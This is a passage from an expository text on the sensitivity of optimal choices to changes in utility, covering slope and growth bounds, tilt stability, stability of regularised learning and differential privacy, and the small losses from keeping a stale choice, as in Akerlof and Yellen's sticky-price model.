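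| Change to −x² | Slope bound κ/μ | Level bound 2√(δ/μ) | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1x | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Add 0.01 sin(10x) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| Add 0.001 sin(1000x) | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.0016 |
| Trench, and a spike rising over a distance of 0.001 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Neither bound is always better, and anyone who knows both κ and δ can use the smaller. The slope bound suits a change spread evenly over the choices, such as a new price or tax. The level bound suits errors that vary erratically from one choice to the next, such as measurement errors. The slope bound of 5 in the last row is useless because no two feasible choices are more than 2 apart.

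### The same bound from the value function

For utilities of the form θx − c(x), the envelope formula gives V′(θ) = x\*(θ), so a limit on how fast the choice moves is also a limit on how fast the slope of V changes. Utility is strongly concave in x when the cost c is strongly convex. The cost is strongly convex with constant μ if and only if the slope of V is Lipschitz with constant 1/μ.

One direction follows from the slope bound. If c is strongly convex with constant μ, then θx − c(x) is strongly concave with the same constant, so each θ has a single best choice. V is therefore differentiable everywhere, and its derivative is that choice. Changing the price by Δθ is a tilt with κ = |Δθ|, so the choice, and therefore the slope of V, changes by at most |Δθ|/μ.

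For the other direction, suppose the slope of V is Lipschitz with constant 1/μ, and let x be optimal at θ. V starts with slope x and can bend upward no faster than a parabola with second derivative 1/μ, so for every θ′

V(θ′) ≤ V(θ) + x(θ′ − θ) + (θ′ − θ)²/(2μ).

Take any other output y. Since V(θ′) is a maximum, V(θ′) ≥ θ′y − c(y), and therefore

c(y) ≥ θ′y − V(θ) − x(θ′ − θ) − (θ′ − θ)²/(2μ).

This holds at every price θ′, so one may pick the price that makes the right-hand side largest, θ′ = θ + μ(y − x). Substituting it, and using V(θ) = θx − c(x), gives

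c(y) ≥ c(x) + θ(y − x) + (μ/2)(y − x)².

The cost curve therefore lies above its tangent at x by at least (μ/2)(y − x)², which is strong convexity.

Zhou traces the first proof to a textbook by Jean-Baptiste Hiriart-Urruty and Claude Lemaréchal. *Online Learning* (2019) states the equivalence for every convex cost function whose graph has no missing boundary points, and for other ways of measuring distance. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) shows that the slope of c and the slope of V are inverse functions under suitable conditions. For a firm, the slope of c is marginal cost and the slope of V is the supply curve, so the two are the same curve with the axes swapped. Marginal cost therefore rises by at least μ per unit of output exactly when supply rises by at most 1/μ per unit of price.

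By the envelope theorem, V′ is the firm's output, so a limit on how fast V′ changes is also a limit on how fast output changes. Such a limit, if it holds at all prices, is equivalent to a lower bound on the curvature of costs. For the firms with costs x² and 0.99x + 0.01x², V″ at a price of 1 is 0.5 and 50 respectively, the reciprocals of μ = 2 and μ = 0.02. The firm with costs x³ − 4x² + 8x jumps from producing nothing to producing 2 units at a price of 4. V has a kink at that price, so V′ has no Lipschitz constant, and no μ exists.

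Zhou's theorem also gives a minimum response. If c is convex and its slope is Lipschitz with constant L, then V is strongly convex with constant 1/L, so the slope of V changes by at least |Δθ|/L. For example, if a firm's marginal cost rises by between 2 and 4 for each extra unit, a price increase of 0.1 raises its output by at least 0.025 and at most 0.05, provided no limit on output binds.

A parameter can also act on several choices at once. *Improving Fast Dual Ascent for MPC* (2013), a paper on algorithms for automatic control, covers the case where a matrix links the parameter to the choices. The slope of V then changes at a rate of at most β²/μ, where β is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list of numbers. Suppose one price θ applies to four products, each costing xᵢ² to make. A unit rise in θ adds 1 to the slope of profit in each of the four outputs, so β = √4 =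 2, and μ = 2. Each output is θ/2, so total output, which is the slope of V, is 2θ. It rises by 2 per unit of price, which equals β²/μ.

When θ enters utility in some other way, the slope of V is still ∂u/∂θ at the optimal choice. This slope can change because θ changes ∂u/∂θ directly, at a rate of at most B with the choice held fixed, or because the choice moves. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* adds the two effects to get a Lipschitz constant of B + β²/μ for the slope of V. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) combines Danskin's theorem with the bound on the choice in the same way, for any convex and bounded feasible set. The reverse does not hold outside the price form, where a smooth V does not guarantee that the choice moves only a little.

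### Replacing one data point

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the slope bound to find out how much a fitted model depends on any single observation. Suppose a statistician has n data points z₁, …, zₙ and wants parameters x that fit them. The loss ℓ(x, z) measures how badly the parameters x fit the point z. Regularised learning minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters, called the regulariser. Written as a maximisation, the utility is

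u(x) = −(1/n)[ℓ(x, z₁) + … + ℓ(x, zₙ)] − (λ/2)|x|²,

where λ > 0 is now the strength of the regulariser. If the loss is convex in x, the first part of u is concave, and the penalty makes the whole strongly concave with μ = λ.

Replace the last point zₙ by a different one. All the other terms cancel in the difference between the two utilities, leaving (1/n) times the difference of two losses. If the loss is Lipschitz in x with constant L, its slope never exceeds L in size, so the slopes of the two utilities differ by at most κ = 2L/n. The fitted parameters therefore move by at most

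κ/μ = 2L/(λn).

With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 data points, replacing one point moves the fit by at most 0.02, however unusual the new point is.

An example with 1,001 numbers reaches this limit. Let 501 of them equal −1 and 500 equal 1, and let the loss be the distance |x − z|, so that L = 1. Without a regulariser, the best x is the median, −1. Changing one −1 to 1 moves the best x to 1, a distance of 2, because the average loss has a slope of only 1/1001 between −1 and 1, and the change reverses that slope. With λ = 0.1, the penalty's slope of 0.1x balances the slope of the average loss at x = −0.00999 before the change and at x = 0.00999 after it. The move is 0.01998, which equals 2/(0.1 × 1001).

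Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) developed this analysis for a broad class of learning methods in *Stability and Generalization*. Their penalty is λ|x|², without the factor of one half, so its strong convexity constant is 2λ. They remove a point instead of replacing one, which changes the slopes by at most L/n, and find that the fit moves by at most L/(2λn). In the notation used here, the bound for removal is L/(λn), half the bound for replacement.

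Bousquet and Elisseeff studied how far the average loss on the training data understates the loss on new data. The training loss tends to be too low because the fit has adapted to its training points. If removing a point hardly changes the fit, the fit cannot have adapted much to that point. Since the loss is Lipschitz, removing a point changes the loss at any data point by at most L × L/(λn). Bousquet and Elisseeff use this to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability, and apply it to the support vector machine, which sorts cases into two classes. For λ = 0.1, inputs of length at most 1 and a million data points, the error rate on new cases is, with 95 per cent probability, at most about 0.05 above the average training loss, with each point's loss capped at 1. For a thousand points, the allowed gap exceeds 1, so the guarantee is empty, although the fit still moves by at most 0.02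 when one point changes.

The support vector machine's loss has a kink, so the proof that compares gradients does not cover it directly. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* avoids gradients by comparing utility at the old and new fits. This gives (λ/2)d² ≤ (2L/n)d, and so a limit of 4L/(λn), twice too large. The missing factor comes back if one compares the new fit x′ with a point z close to it, a fraction t of the way back to x. By strong concavity and the fall of at least (μ/2)d² from x to x′,

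u(z) − u(x′) ≥ t[u(x) − u(x′)] + (μ/2)t(1 − t)d² ≥ (μ/2)t(2 − t)d².

Since x′ is best under w, the difference w − u must be larger at x′ than at z by at least this amount. If that difference is Lipschitz with constant κ, it can change by at most κtd between the two, so dividing by td gives κ ≥ (μ/2)(2 − t)d. Setting t = 1 gives the looser limit, and letting t shrink to zero gives d ≤ κ/μ. The slope bound therefore holds for losses with kinks, with κ as the Lipschitz constant of the change in utility. *Differentially-Private Logistic Regression for Detecting Multiple-SNP Association in GWAS Databases* (2014) reaches the same constant by a different route. It treats the regulariser and the n − 1 unchanged data points as a shared strongly convex function, to which the old and new data points each add a convex term with Lipschitz constant L/n.

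The limit also determines how much noise is needed to hide one person's data. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* adds random noise b to the fitted parameters before publishing them. This is meant to achieve differential privacy with parameter ε, which requires that changing one person's data never multiply the probability of any published result by more than e^ε. With L = 1, the noise has a probability density proportional to exp(−nλε|b|/2). One person can shift the fit by at most 2/(λn), which changes this density by a factor of at most e^ε. For a single parameter with n = 1,000, λ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the average size of the noise is 0.02, the same as the largest shift one person can cause. The noise needed grows in proportion to 1/λ as the regulariser weakens.

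## Bounds at flat, sharp and constrained maxima

To bound how far the best choice moves, it is enough to know how fast utility falls away from the old optimum. This condition is weaker than strong concavity, which restricts the curvature of utility at every choice, and it also covers maxima that are flatter or sharper than the top of a parabola.

Let x be the best choice under the old utility u. Utility satisfies a growth condition with constant α > 0 and power p ≥ 1 if every feasible choice y at distance d from x has

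u(x) − u(y) ≥ αd^p.

For minimisation problems, *Hölder Stable Minimizer, Tilt Stability, and Regularity* uses the name "sharp minimizer" of order p for such a point.

Let w be the new utility, and suppose that the difference w − u is Lipschitz with constant κ. Let x′ be a best choice under w, at distance d from x. Since w(x′) ≥ w(x),

u(x) − u(x′) ≤ [w(x′) − u(x′)] − [w(x) − u(x)] ≤ κd.

By the growth condition the left-hand side is at least αd^p, so αd^p ≤ κd. If p is above 1, dividing by αd and taking a root gives the growth bound:

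d ≤ (κ/α)^(1/(p−1)).

Domínguez Corella and Lê prove the bound this way. The proof uses no derivatives and doesn't require a concave utility or a convex feasible set.

When p = 2, the bound is κ/α, so the choice moves at most in proportion to the change in slope. J. Frédéric Bonnans and Alexander Shapiro published this bound in 1998. When p = 4, the bound is the cube root of κ/α, so a small change in slope can move the choice by a much larger amount. When p = 1, the inequality becomes αd ≤ κd. If κ is below α, this holds only when d = 0, so the choice does not move.

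The table applies the bound to −|x|^p, for which α = 1, when a tilt moves the best choice away from zero.

| Utility | Bound, tilt 0.1x | Actual move | Bound, tilt 0.001x | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −\|x\| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −\|x\|^1.5 | 0.01 | 0.0044 | 0.000001 | 0.0000004 |
| −x² | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| −x⁴ | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.063 |

Reducing the tilt by a factor of 100 reduces the shift in the optimal choice by a factor of 100 on the parabola, but by a factor of less than 5 on the quartic.

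Choices that come in whole units often have sharp maxima. For example, at a price of 1.4, the firm that produces whole units at a cost of x²/2 earns 0.9 from one unit, 0.8 from two, and less from any other output. Profit falls by at least 0.1 per unit of distance from the best output, so the growth condition holds with p = 1 and α = 0.1. A price rise of less than 0.1 therefore leaves output at one unit.

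If we know only that the levels of u and w differ by at most δ, the same comparison gives αd^p ≤ 2δ, so d ≤ (2δ/α)^(1/p). A sharp maximum no longer guarantees that the choice stays the same, because a narrow spike near the old optimum can be higher. With utility −|x| and δ = 0.01, the choice can move by up to 0.02.

### The price of knowing less

A strongly concave utility with constant μ satisfies the growth condition with p = 2 and α = μ/2, so the growth bound is 2κ/μ, twice the slope bound κ/μ. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) applies Bonnans and Shapiro's result to strongly convex objectives and obtains the same bound, written as 2L/λ, where L and λ correspond to κ and μ.

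The slope bound uses the curvature of u all the way from x to x′. The growth condition restricts only how far u at x′ lies below u at x, so for some functions the best choice can move almost as far as the growth bound allows. Let utility be −0.1|x| when x is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −x² further out. This function lies on or below −x² everywhere, so α = 1, and it is also concave. Adding a tilt of 0.101x makes utility rise slightly as x goes from 0 to 0.1 and fall after that, so the best choice moves from 0 to 0.1, just under the growth bound of 0.101. The same tilt moves the best choice under −x² by only 0.0505.

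For changes in level, the bound (2δ/α)^(1/p) reduces to the one for strongly concave utility, 2√(δ/μ), when α = μ/2 and p = 2. The two agree because the proof for strongly concave utility used only how fast u falls away from its peak.

Growth is also necessary for a stable choice. Suppose the feasible set is closed and bounded, the old optimum is at zero, and every tilt with slope s moves the best choice by at most Ks. Take any choice y at distance d, and tilt utility in the direction of y, which adds sd to the utility of y. The new best choice is at least as good as y. It lies within Ks of zero, so the tilt adds at most Ks² to its utility, and its old utility is at most u(0). Hence

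u(0) − u(y) ≥ sd − Ks².

This holds for every s, and s = d/(2K) gives the strongest bound, u(0) − u(y) ≥ d²/(4K), so utility must fall at least quadratically in d. Domínguez Corella and Lê prove the corresponding equivalence for every power above 1. They also show that if the choice is stable under tilts, it is stable with the same power under every Lipschitz change in utility.

If the added term is concave, κ need only be its steepness at the old optimum, since a concave function cannot rise faster further away. For example, a firm with profit x − x² produces 0.5. The slope of a tax of 0.1x² grows without limit as output rises, so no finite κ covers all outputs. But the slope at the old output is 0.1, so with α = 1 the firm's output moves by at most 0.1. It actually falls to about 0.455.

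### Why these bounds are often local

A growth condition usually comes from derivatives at the old optimum, which describe utility only nearby. For minimisation, the lecture notes *Optimality conditions in the convex case* (2014) prove that a function grows at least quadratically within some distance of a point where it has zero slope and curves upward in every direction. The growth bound then applies to the best choice within that distance, and a better choice may exist farther away.

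The earlier utility, with peaks of 1 at x = 0 and 0.99 at x = 10, shows how α depends on the interval. Up to a distance of 5 from zero, utility falls by d², so α = 1. Over the whole interval from 0 to 10, α can be only about 0.0001, because utility at a distance of 10 is only 0.01 lower. For the earlier tilt of 0.002x, the local bound is 0.002, which holds for the nearer peak. The bound for the whole interval is about 20, which is no help because the interval is only 10 long.

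Even where growth holds everywhere, it bounds only the best choices. Domínguez Corella and Lê give an example that, written as a maximisation, is −2x² − x³ sin(1/x²) for x between −1 and 1, with value 0 at zero. This function never exceeds −x², so α = 1. But it has infinitely many local peaks close to zero, and a person who tries only small steps can stop at one of them before any change to the utility function. The slope bound for strongly concave utility also covers local peaks.

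### The exact rate at a smooth maximum

When utility is smooth, one can calculate the response to a very small change instead of bounding it. Suppose u has continuous second derivatives and the best choice lies away from the edges of the feasible set. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of u in x at that choice, and suppose that utility curves downward in every direction there. Let u_xθ list how fast the slope of utility in each choice variable changes with θ. Differentiating the first-order conditions along the optimal path, as in the case of a single choice variable, gives

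H·(dx\*/dθ) + u_xθ = 0,

and since H has an inverse,

dx\*/dθ = −H⁻¹·u_xθ.

This is the earlier implicit function formula, with the matrix H in place of a single second derivative.

With several variables, H can be close to singular, meaning close to having no inverse, even though utility curves strongly in each variable taken alone. Suppose a firm sells two products that help each other, with profit

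θx₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² + 2sx₁x₂,

where s lies between 0 and 1. The second derivative in each output is always −2. The formula gives

dx₁/dθ = 1/(2(1 − s²)) and dx₂/dθ = s/(2(1 − s²)).

| Strength of the link, s | Response of x₁ | Response of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 25.1 | 24.9 |

The firm reacts strongly because raising both outputs together lowers its profit only slightly. The curvature of profit in that direction is −2(1 − s), which goes to zero as s approaches 1. If we measured the curvature one product at a time, we would expect a response of 0.5 for every value of s.

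A very high rate of change at a point does not imply a very large move in the optimal choice. Let u = θx − 0.01x² − x⁴. At θ = 0 the best choice is zero, and its rate of change with θ is 1/0.02 = 50. Raising θ to 0.0001 moves the choice by 0.004975, close to the predicted 0.005. Raising it to 0.004 moves the choice by about 0.084, well below the predicted 0.2, because the quartic term adds curvature away from zero. The growth condition holds with p = 4 and α = 1, which limits this move to 0.16. It also holds with p = 2 and α = 0.01, but that gives a looser limit of 0.4.

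### Constraints that hold the choice still

If the firm with profit θx − x² can produce at most 0.6, its best output is θ/2 until the price θ reaches 1.2, and 0.6 at every higher price.

| Price θ | Output without the cap | Output with the cap | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

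Output as a function of price has a kink at 1.2, where its slope drops from 0.5 to 0. Maximum profit, V, has no kink there, because its slope is output, which does not jump. Its second derivative, V″, drops from 0.5 to 0.

At a price of 1.5, profit still rises at a rate of 0.3 when output reaches the cap. Cutting output by d therefore lowers profit by at least 0.3d, and the maximum is sharp with p = 1 and α = 0.3. No change in profit with κ below 0.3 moves the choice, so the price can fall by 0.3 before output responds. The multiplier thus measures both the value of a looser cap and how much the slope of profit can change before the choice moves.

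A constraint can keep the optimal choice stable in a direction where utility has no curvature. Let utility be −x₁²/2 − x₂, with x₂ ≥ 0. H is singular because utility is linear in x₂. A tilt in x₁ moves x₁ in proportion to the tilt's slope, and a tilt in x₂ with a slope below 1 leaves x₂ at zero.

When a binding cap moves, the choice moves with it one for one, however sharply curved profit is. Bounds based on κ don't cover this case because they assume a fixed feasible set. For concave quadratic utility with linear constraints, Cánovas, Fukushima and Parra (2025), in *Lispchitz modulus of the argmin mapping in convex quadratic optimization*, give the exact Lipschitz constant when both the tilt and the constraint limits can change. This is the smallest constant that works for all sufficiently small changes around a given problem. They assume that some choice strictly satisfies every constraint.

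Their method treats some of the constraints that hold with equality as fixed equations and ignores the rest. The first-order conditions then form a linear system, and its solution gives the rate at which the choice responds. The method repeats this for every eligible set of constraints and takes the largest rate. A set is eligible if its constraint gradients are linearly independent and the first-order condition holds with nonnegative multipliers.

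The firm has two eligible sets at a price of 1.2. Output moves by 0.5 per unit of price if the set is empty, and by 1 per unit of the cap if the set contains the cap. If the size of a joint change is the larger of the change in price and the change in the cap, the exact constant is 1.

Constraints with a multiplier of zero are easy to overlook, but they can affect how far the best choice moves. Cánovas and colleagues give an example that amounts to maximising −(x₁² + x₂²)/2 subject to x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂/10 ≥ 0. The best choice is (1, 0). The second constraint holds with equality but has a multiplier of zero, because x₂ = 0 would be best without it. If both limits rise by 0.01, the constraints become x₁ ≥ 1.01 and x₂ ≥ 0.1, and the best choice moves by about 0.1005, which is √101 times the change in the limits. A calculation that leaves out the second constraint gives a constant of only √2.

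### Curved and moving constraints

A curved edge of the feasible set can make the growth condition hold even when utility is linear. Suppose utility is x₂ and the choice must lie in a disc of radius 1 around zero. The second derivatives of utility are all zero, but the best choice (0, 1) satisfies the growth condition with p = 2 and α = 1/2, because the edge of the disc bends away from the direction in which utility rises. Adding 0.1x₁ to utility moves the choice by about 0.1, within the growth bound of 0.2. If the feasible set is instead a square with sides parallel to the axes, every point on its top edge is optimal, and adding 0.1x₁ makes the top right corner the only best choice.

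Christof and Wachsmuth (2017), in *No-Gap Second-Order Conditions via a Directional Curvature Functional*, turn this into a general test by adding the curvature of the feasible set, weighted by the slope of the objective at the optimum, to the second derivative of the objective. In finite dimensions, the loss from moving away from a maximum grows at least quadratically only if this total is negative in every direction along which the objective is flat to first order. The curvature term never raises the total when the feasible set is convex, but it can when the set is not convex.

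If the constraints also move, the optimal choice can change in proportion to the square root of the parameter change, even when utility is strongly concave. Suppose utility is −x² and the constraint is x² ≥ θ. The best choice is 0 at θ = 0 and either 0.01 or −0.01 at θ = 0.0001, so the choice moves a hundred times as far as the parameter. Gfrerer and Klatte (2016), in *Lipschitz and Hölder stability of optimization problems and generalized equations*, give conditions that separate this case from one where the choice moves at most in proportion to the change in the problem. They measure that change at the old optimum by adding the changes in the slopes of the objective and constraints to the changes in the constraint levels. Under their stronger conditions, the choice moves at most in proportion to this total. Under the weaker ones, the same bound holds with the change in constraint levels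 replaced by its square root.

### Tilt stability

The growth bound limits how far a change in utility can move the best choice from its original position, but not how far apart the best choices can be under two similar changes. For example, joining neighbouring points of the curve −x² at x = 0, ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and so on with straight lines gives a function that lies on or below −x², so it satisfies the growth condition with α = 1. But its best choice under a tilt is always one of these values of x, except at ties. When the tilt rises from 0.0117x to 0.0118x, the best choice doubles from 1/256 to 1/128. Jumps like this occur at arbitrarily small tilts.

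In 1998 Poliquin and Rockafellar introduced a stricter requirement in *Tilt Stability of a Local Minimum*. Applied to maximisation, it calls a local maximum tilt-stable if, for every sufficiently small tilt, exactly one choice is best among those near the maximum, and that choice is a Lipschitz function of the tilt. If utility has continuous second derivatives and the local maximum is away from the edges of the feasible set, tilt stability is equivalent to downward curvature in every direction at the maximum. The function made of straight lines does not meet the requirement.

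It lacks uniform quadratic growth, which requires that, after any small tilt, the tilted utility fall by at least (c/2)d² at distance d from its own best choice, with the same c > 0 for all tilts. Nghia (2024) states in *Geometric characterizations of Lipschitz stability for convex optimization problems* that, for convex minimisation problems, this condition is equivalent to tilt stability.

One direction takes two lines and recovers the missing factor of 2. Let x and x′ be the best choices under the tilts s·x and s′·x. Each tilted utility falls by at least (c/2)d² between its own best choice and the other one. Adding these two inequalities cancels u and leaves

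(s′ − s)·(x′ − x) ≥ cd²,

so d is at most |s′ − s|/c. This is the slope bound with c in place of μ.

Tilt stability does not require utility to be concave near the maximum. Benko and Rockafellar (2026), in *Variational Sufficiency and Solution Stability in Optimization*, connect it to a property they call variational strong convexity. In a maximisation problem, the property requires a strongly concave function that is nowhere below utility near the maximum and has the same values, slopes and best choices as utility wherever a small tilt could put the optimum. If that function is strongly concave with constant μ, the best choice is Lipschitz in the tilt with constant 1/μ. The sharp peak of −|x| has the property for every μ, although its two sides are straight. Near zero, −|x|/2 − (μ/2)x² is never below −|x|, and both functions are maximised at zero under every tilt with a slope below 0.5 in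 absolute value.

Benko and Rockafellar also show that, at a tilt-stable point, the best value attainable nearby is differentiable in the tilt, and its gradient gives the choice. This is a local form of Hotelling's lemma.

In some problems, uniqueness is enough to make the solution Lipschitz. The group Lasso recovers a signal from noisy data by minimising the misfit plus a penalty that tends to set whole groups of coefficients to zero. For this method and a related one that recovers matrices, Nghia proves that if the solution is unique for all nearby data and penalty strengths, it is Lipschitz in both. Uniqueness is not enough in general, and the quartic −x⁴ is a counterexample.

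A one-coefficient example shows how such a penalty stabilises the choice. Let utility be −(x − b)²/2 − m|x|, where b is the observation and m is the penalty strength. With b = 0.3 and m = 0.5, the best x is zero, and the maximum is sharp with α = m − b = 0.2. As b rises, the best x stays at zero until b exceeds m = 0.5, then increases one for one with b.

### Full stability

*Stability of Locally Optimal Solutions* (Levy, Poliquin and Rockafellar, 2000) extended tilt stability to problems with an additional parameter that may affect the utility, the constraints or both. A local maximum is fully stable if the best nearby choice is unique and both that choice and the value are Lipschitz in the tilt and the parameter together. The capped firm's maximum is fully stable, with the price as the tilt and the cap as the parameter.

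A small change in a constraint can destroy tilt stability. Suppose utility is −x² and the constraint is x² ≥ θ. At θ = 0, the maximum is tilt-stable, since adding sx to utility moves the best choice to s/2. At θ = 0.0001, the best choices are 0.01 and −0.01, and an arbitrarily small tilt decides between them.

Benko and Rockafellar (2026) study strong variational sufficiency, a condition that applies the idea behind variational strong convexity to the choice and the parameter jointly. Under a mild restriction on how the constraints vary, full stability implies this condition. The condition in turn implies a weaker property, that the choice is Lipschitz in the tilt but only continuous in the parameter. They show by counterexample that the condition does not imply full stability unless there is also a finite limit on the rate at which the choice responds to the parameter near the starting point.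 Whether the weaker property implies strong variational sufficiency is still open.

Full stability concerns the choice and the value, but not the multipliers, which need not be unique. If the firm's cap is written twice, as two constraints x ≤ 0.6, output at a price of 1.5 is still 0.6 and responds to changes exactly as before, but any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 0.3 satisfy the first-order condition. Tran (2013) shows in *Full Stability in Optimization* that strong regularity, an older requirement due to Stephen Robinson that also covers the multipliers, is more demanding than full stability, and that the two coincide when the constraints satisfy a non-degeneracy condition, which the duplicated cap violates. Benko and Rockafellar (2024) explain in *Primal-Dual Stability in Local Optimality* that, in classical problems with smooth constraints, having both Lipschitz dependence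 of the choice and a unique set of multipliers requires the gradients of the binding constraints to be linearly independent and a strengthened second-order condition to hold at the optimum.

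## What it costs to keep the old choice

A small change in utility can move the best choice a long way, yet a chooser who keeps the old choice may lose very little. As before, let u be the old utility, w the new one, x the best choice under u and x′ a best choice under w. The stale-choice loss is w(x′) − w(x).

If u and w differ by at most δ at every feasible choice, the loss is limited even when nothing is known about curvature. Split it into three parts:

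w(x′) − w(x) = [w(x′) − u(x′)] + [u(x′) − u(x)] + [u(x) − w(x)].

The first and last brackets are at most δ each, and the middle one is at most zero because x is best under u. Hence

loss ≤ 2δ.

This bound holds for any feasible set and for utilities with kinks or jumps, as long as both utilities have a best choice. The loss can equal the bound even with only two options. If both are worth 1, the chooser picks the first, and a change then lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, keeping the first loses 0.02. As with the bound on the move, one can first subtract any constant from w − u, so the loss is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of w − u.

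For the price-taking firm this limit is much too loose. If the firm can produce at most one unit, a price rise of 0.1 adds between 0 and 0.1 to its profit, so the loss is at most 0.1. The true loss is 0.0025. A better limit uses the change in slopes. Suppose that w − u is Lipschitz with constant κ, that u is strongly concave with constant μ, and that x and x′ are a distance d apart. Moving from x to x′ raises w − u by at most κd, and it lowers u by at least (μ/2)d². So

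w(x′) − w(x) ≤ κd − (μ/2)d².

The right-hand side is largest at d = κ/μ, where it equals κ²/(2μ). Therefore, however far the choice moves,

loss ≤ κ²/(2μ).

With κ = 0.1 and μ = 2, the limit κ²/(2μ) is 0.01/4 = 0.0025, which equals the firm's loss. If changing a parameter θ by Δθ changes the slope of utility by at most β|Δθ|, the limit becomes β²(Δθ)²/(2μ), which is second order in Δθ.

This proof works for a new utility w of any shape. The same bound holds if w is strongly concave and u is not, provided both are differentiable and the feasible set is convex. Then w(x′) − w(x) is at most the slope of w at x times the step to x′, minus (μ/2)d². Since u cannot rise to first order from x toward x′, w rises at a rate of at most κ in that direction, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

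A growth condition also bounds the loss, with αd^p replacing (μ/2)d². When p = 2, the bound is κ²/(4α), which equals κ²/(2μ) for α = μ/2. Knowing only the growth condition doubled the bound on the move, but it leaves the bound on the loss unchanged. When p = 4 and α = 1, the bound is the largest value of κd − d⁴, which is (3/4)κ(κ/4)^(1/3). For the quartic −x⁴ and a tilt of 0.004x, this equals the true loss, 0.0003. Making the tilt a thousand times smaller makes the loss ten thousand times smaller, whereas on a parabola the loss would be a million times smaller.

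The table gives both limits for changes from the earlier sections. The feasible choices run from −1 to 1, except in the last row, where they run from 0 to 10.

| Utility before | Added term | Move in best choice | κ²/(2μ) | 2δ | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x² | 0.1x | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| −x² | 0.01 sin(10x) | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.0023 |
| −x² | 0.001 sin(1000x) | 0.0016 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
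| −x⁴ | 0.004x | 0.1 | no μ | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| −0.001x | 0.002x | 2 | no μ | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Two peaks | 0.002x | 10 | no μ | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The tilt that moves the choice by 10 costs only four times as much to ignore as the one that moves it by 0.05.

### Choosing with a slightly wrong utility

The same proofs apply when utility stays fixed but someone estimates it with error. Let u be the estimated utility and w the true utility. The stale choice is then the one that maximizes u, and the loss is how much less true utility it gives than the best choice under w.

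Suppose a retailer estimates the yearly profit of fifty possible sites, each to within 10,000. If it picks the site with the highest estimate, its profit is at most 20,000 below that of the best site. If it instead picks a site whose estimate is within 5,000 of the highest, the middle bracket in the first proof can be as large as 5,000, and the maximum shortfall rises to 25,000.

When the choice is continuous and the estimated utility is strongly concave, the limit κ²/(2μ) applies, and μ can come from the estimate alone. The retailer doesn't need to know how sharply true profit curves, only how far off the slopes of its estimate might be.

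### When the loss is first order

The loss is second order in the examples with a parabola because utility is flat at its peak. When the peak is sharp and its location shifts, the loss is proportional to the shift. Suppose a baker has an order for θ loaves and loses 1 unit of utility for every loaf too many or too few, so baking x loaves gives utility −|x − θ|. If the order rises by 10 loaves and the baker still bakes the old number, the loss is 10, and if it rises by 1 loaf, the loss is 1. Adding a linear term whose slope is below 1 in absolute value does not move this peak, so keeping the old choice causes no loss.

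Constraints can have the same effect. The firm with an output cap of 0.6 earns 0.54 at a price of 1.5. If the cap rises to 0.61 and the firm stays at 0.6, it forgoes 0.0029 in profit, close to the multiplier of 0.3 times the change in the cap, which is 0.003.

With discrete options, the loss depends on how close the chooser was to a tie. The firm that produces whole units at a cost of x²/2 is indifferent between one unit and two at a price of 1.5. If it makes one unit and the price rises to 1.6, staying at one unit loses 0.1 in profit, the full price rise on the second unit. If the price rose from 1.3 to 1.4 instead, staying at one unit would lose nothing.

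Across many such firms, the average loss is still second order. Suppose their prices are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and every price rises by 0.1. Only the tenth of firms with initial prices above 1.4 should add a unit. If they don't, they lose between 0 and 0.1 each, or 0.05 on average, which is first order in the price change. The other firms lose nothing, so the average loss over all firms is 0.005, the same as κ²/(2μ) gives for a smooth firm with the same cost curve.

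### Sticky prices and near-rational firms

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen's *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (1985) builds a theory of recessions on the difference between first-order and second-order effects. If every firm adjusted its prices in proportion to the money supply, a change in the money supply would not affect output or employment. Many firms do not adjust at once, and economists had struggled to explain why they would give up profit by waiting. Akerlof and Yellen answered that these firms give up very little. They call behaviour near-rational if it causes only a small loss compared with the optimum.

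In Akerlof and Yellen's 1985 model, firms sell differentiated products, so each has some control over its price. Firms also pay wages high enough to encourage effort, which leaves some people unemployed who would work at the going wage. All firms start at their optimal wage and price. When the money supply changes, some keep their old wage and price while the rest adjust fully. A firm that doesn't adjust has a loss that is second order in the size of the shock, because it started at its optimum, but the change in total employment is first order.

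A stripped-down version, in which every firm keeps its wage and price, shows how. Let q be a firm's price relative to the average price, and let m be the money supply divided by the average price. The firm sells x = m/q³ units and needs x² units of labour, which cost x²/3. Its profit, measured in goods, is

qx − x²/3 = m/q² − m²/(3q⁶).

At m = 1 the best relative price is q = 1, and profit is 0.667. If the money supply rises by 5 per cent and no price changes, m becomes 1.05, and every firm sells 5 per cent more and hires 10.25 per cent more labour. A single firm would do best to raise its price by about 1.2 per cent and earn 0.6831. If it keeps its price it earns 0.6825, so it loses less than 0.1 per cent of profit. If the money supply rises by 10 per cent, employment rises by 21 per cent and the loss is still below 0.4 per cent.

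| Rise in money supply | Rise in output | Rise in employment | Firm's loss, share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10.25% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 0.36% |

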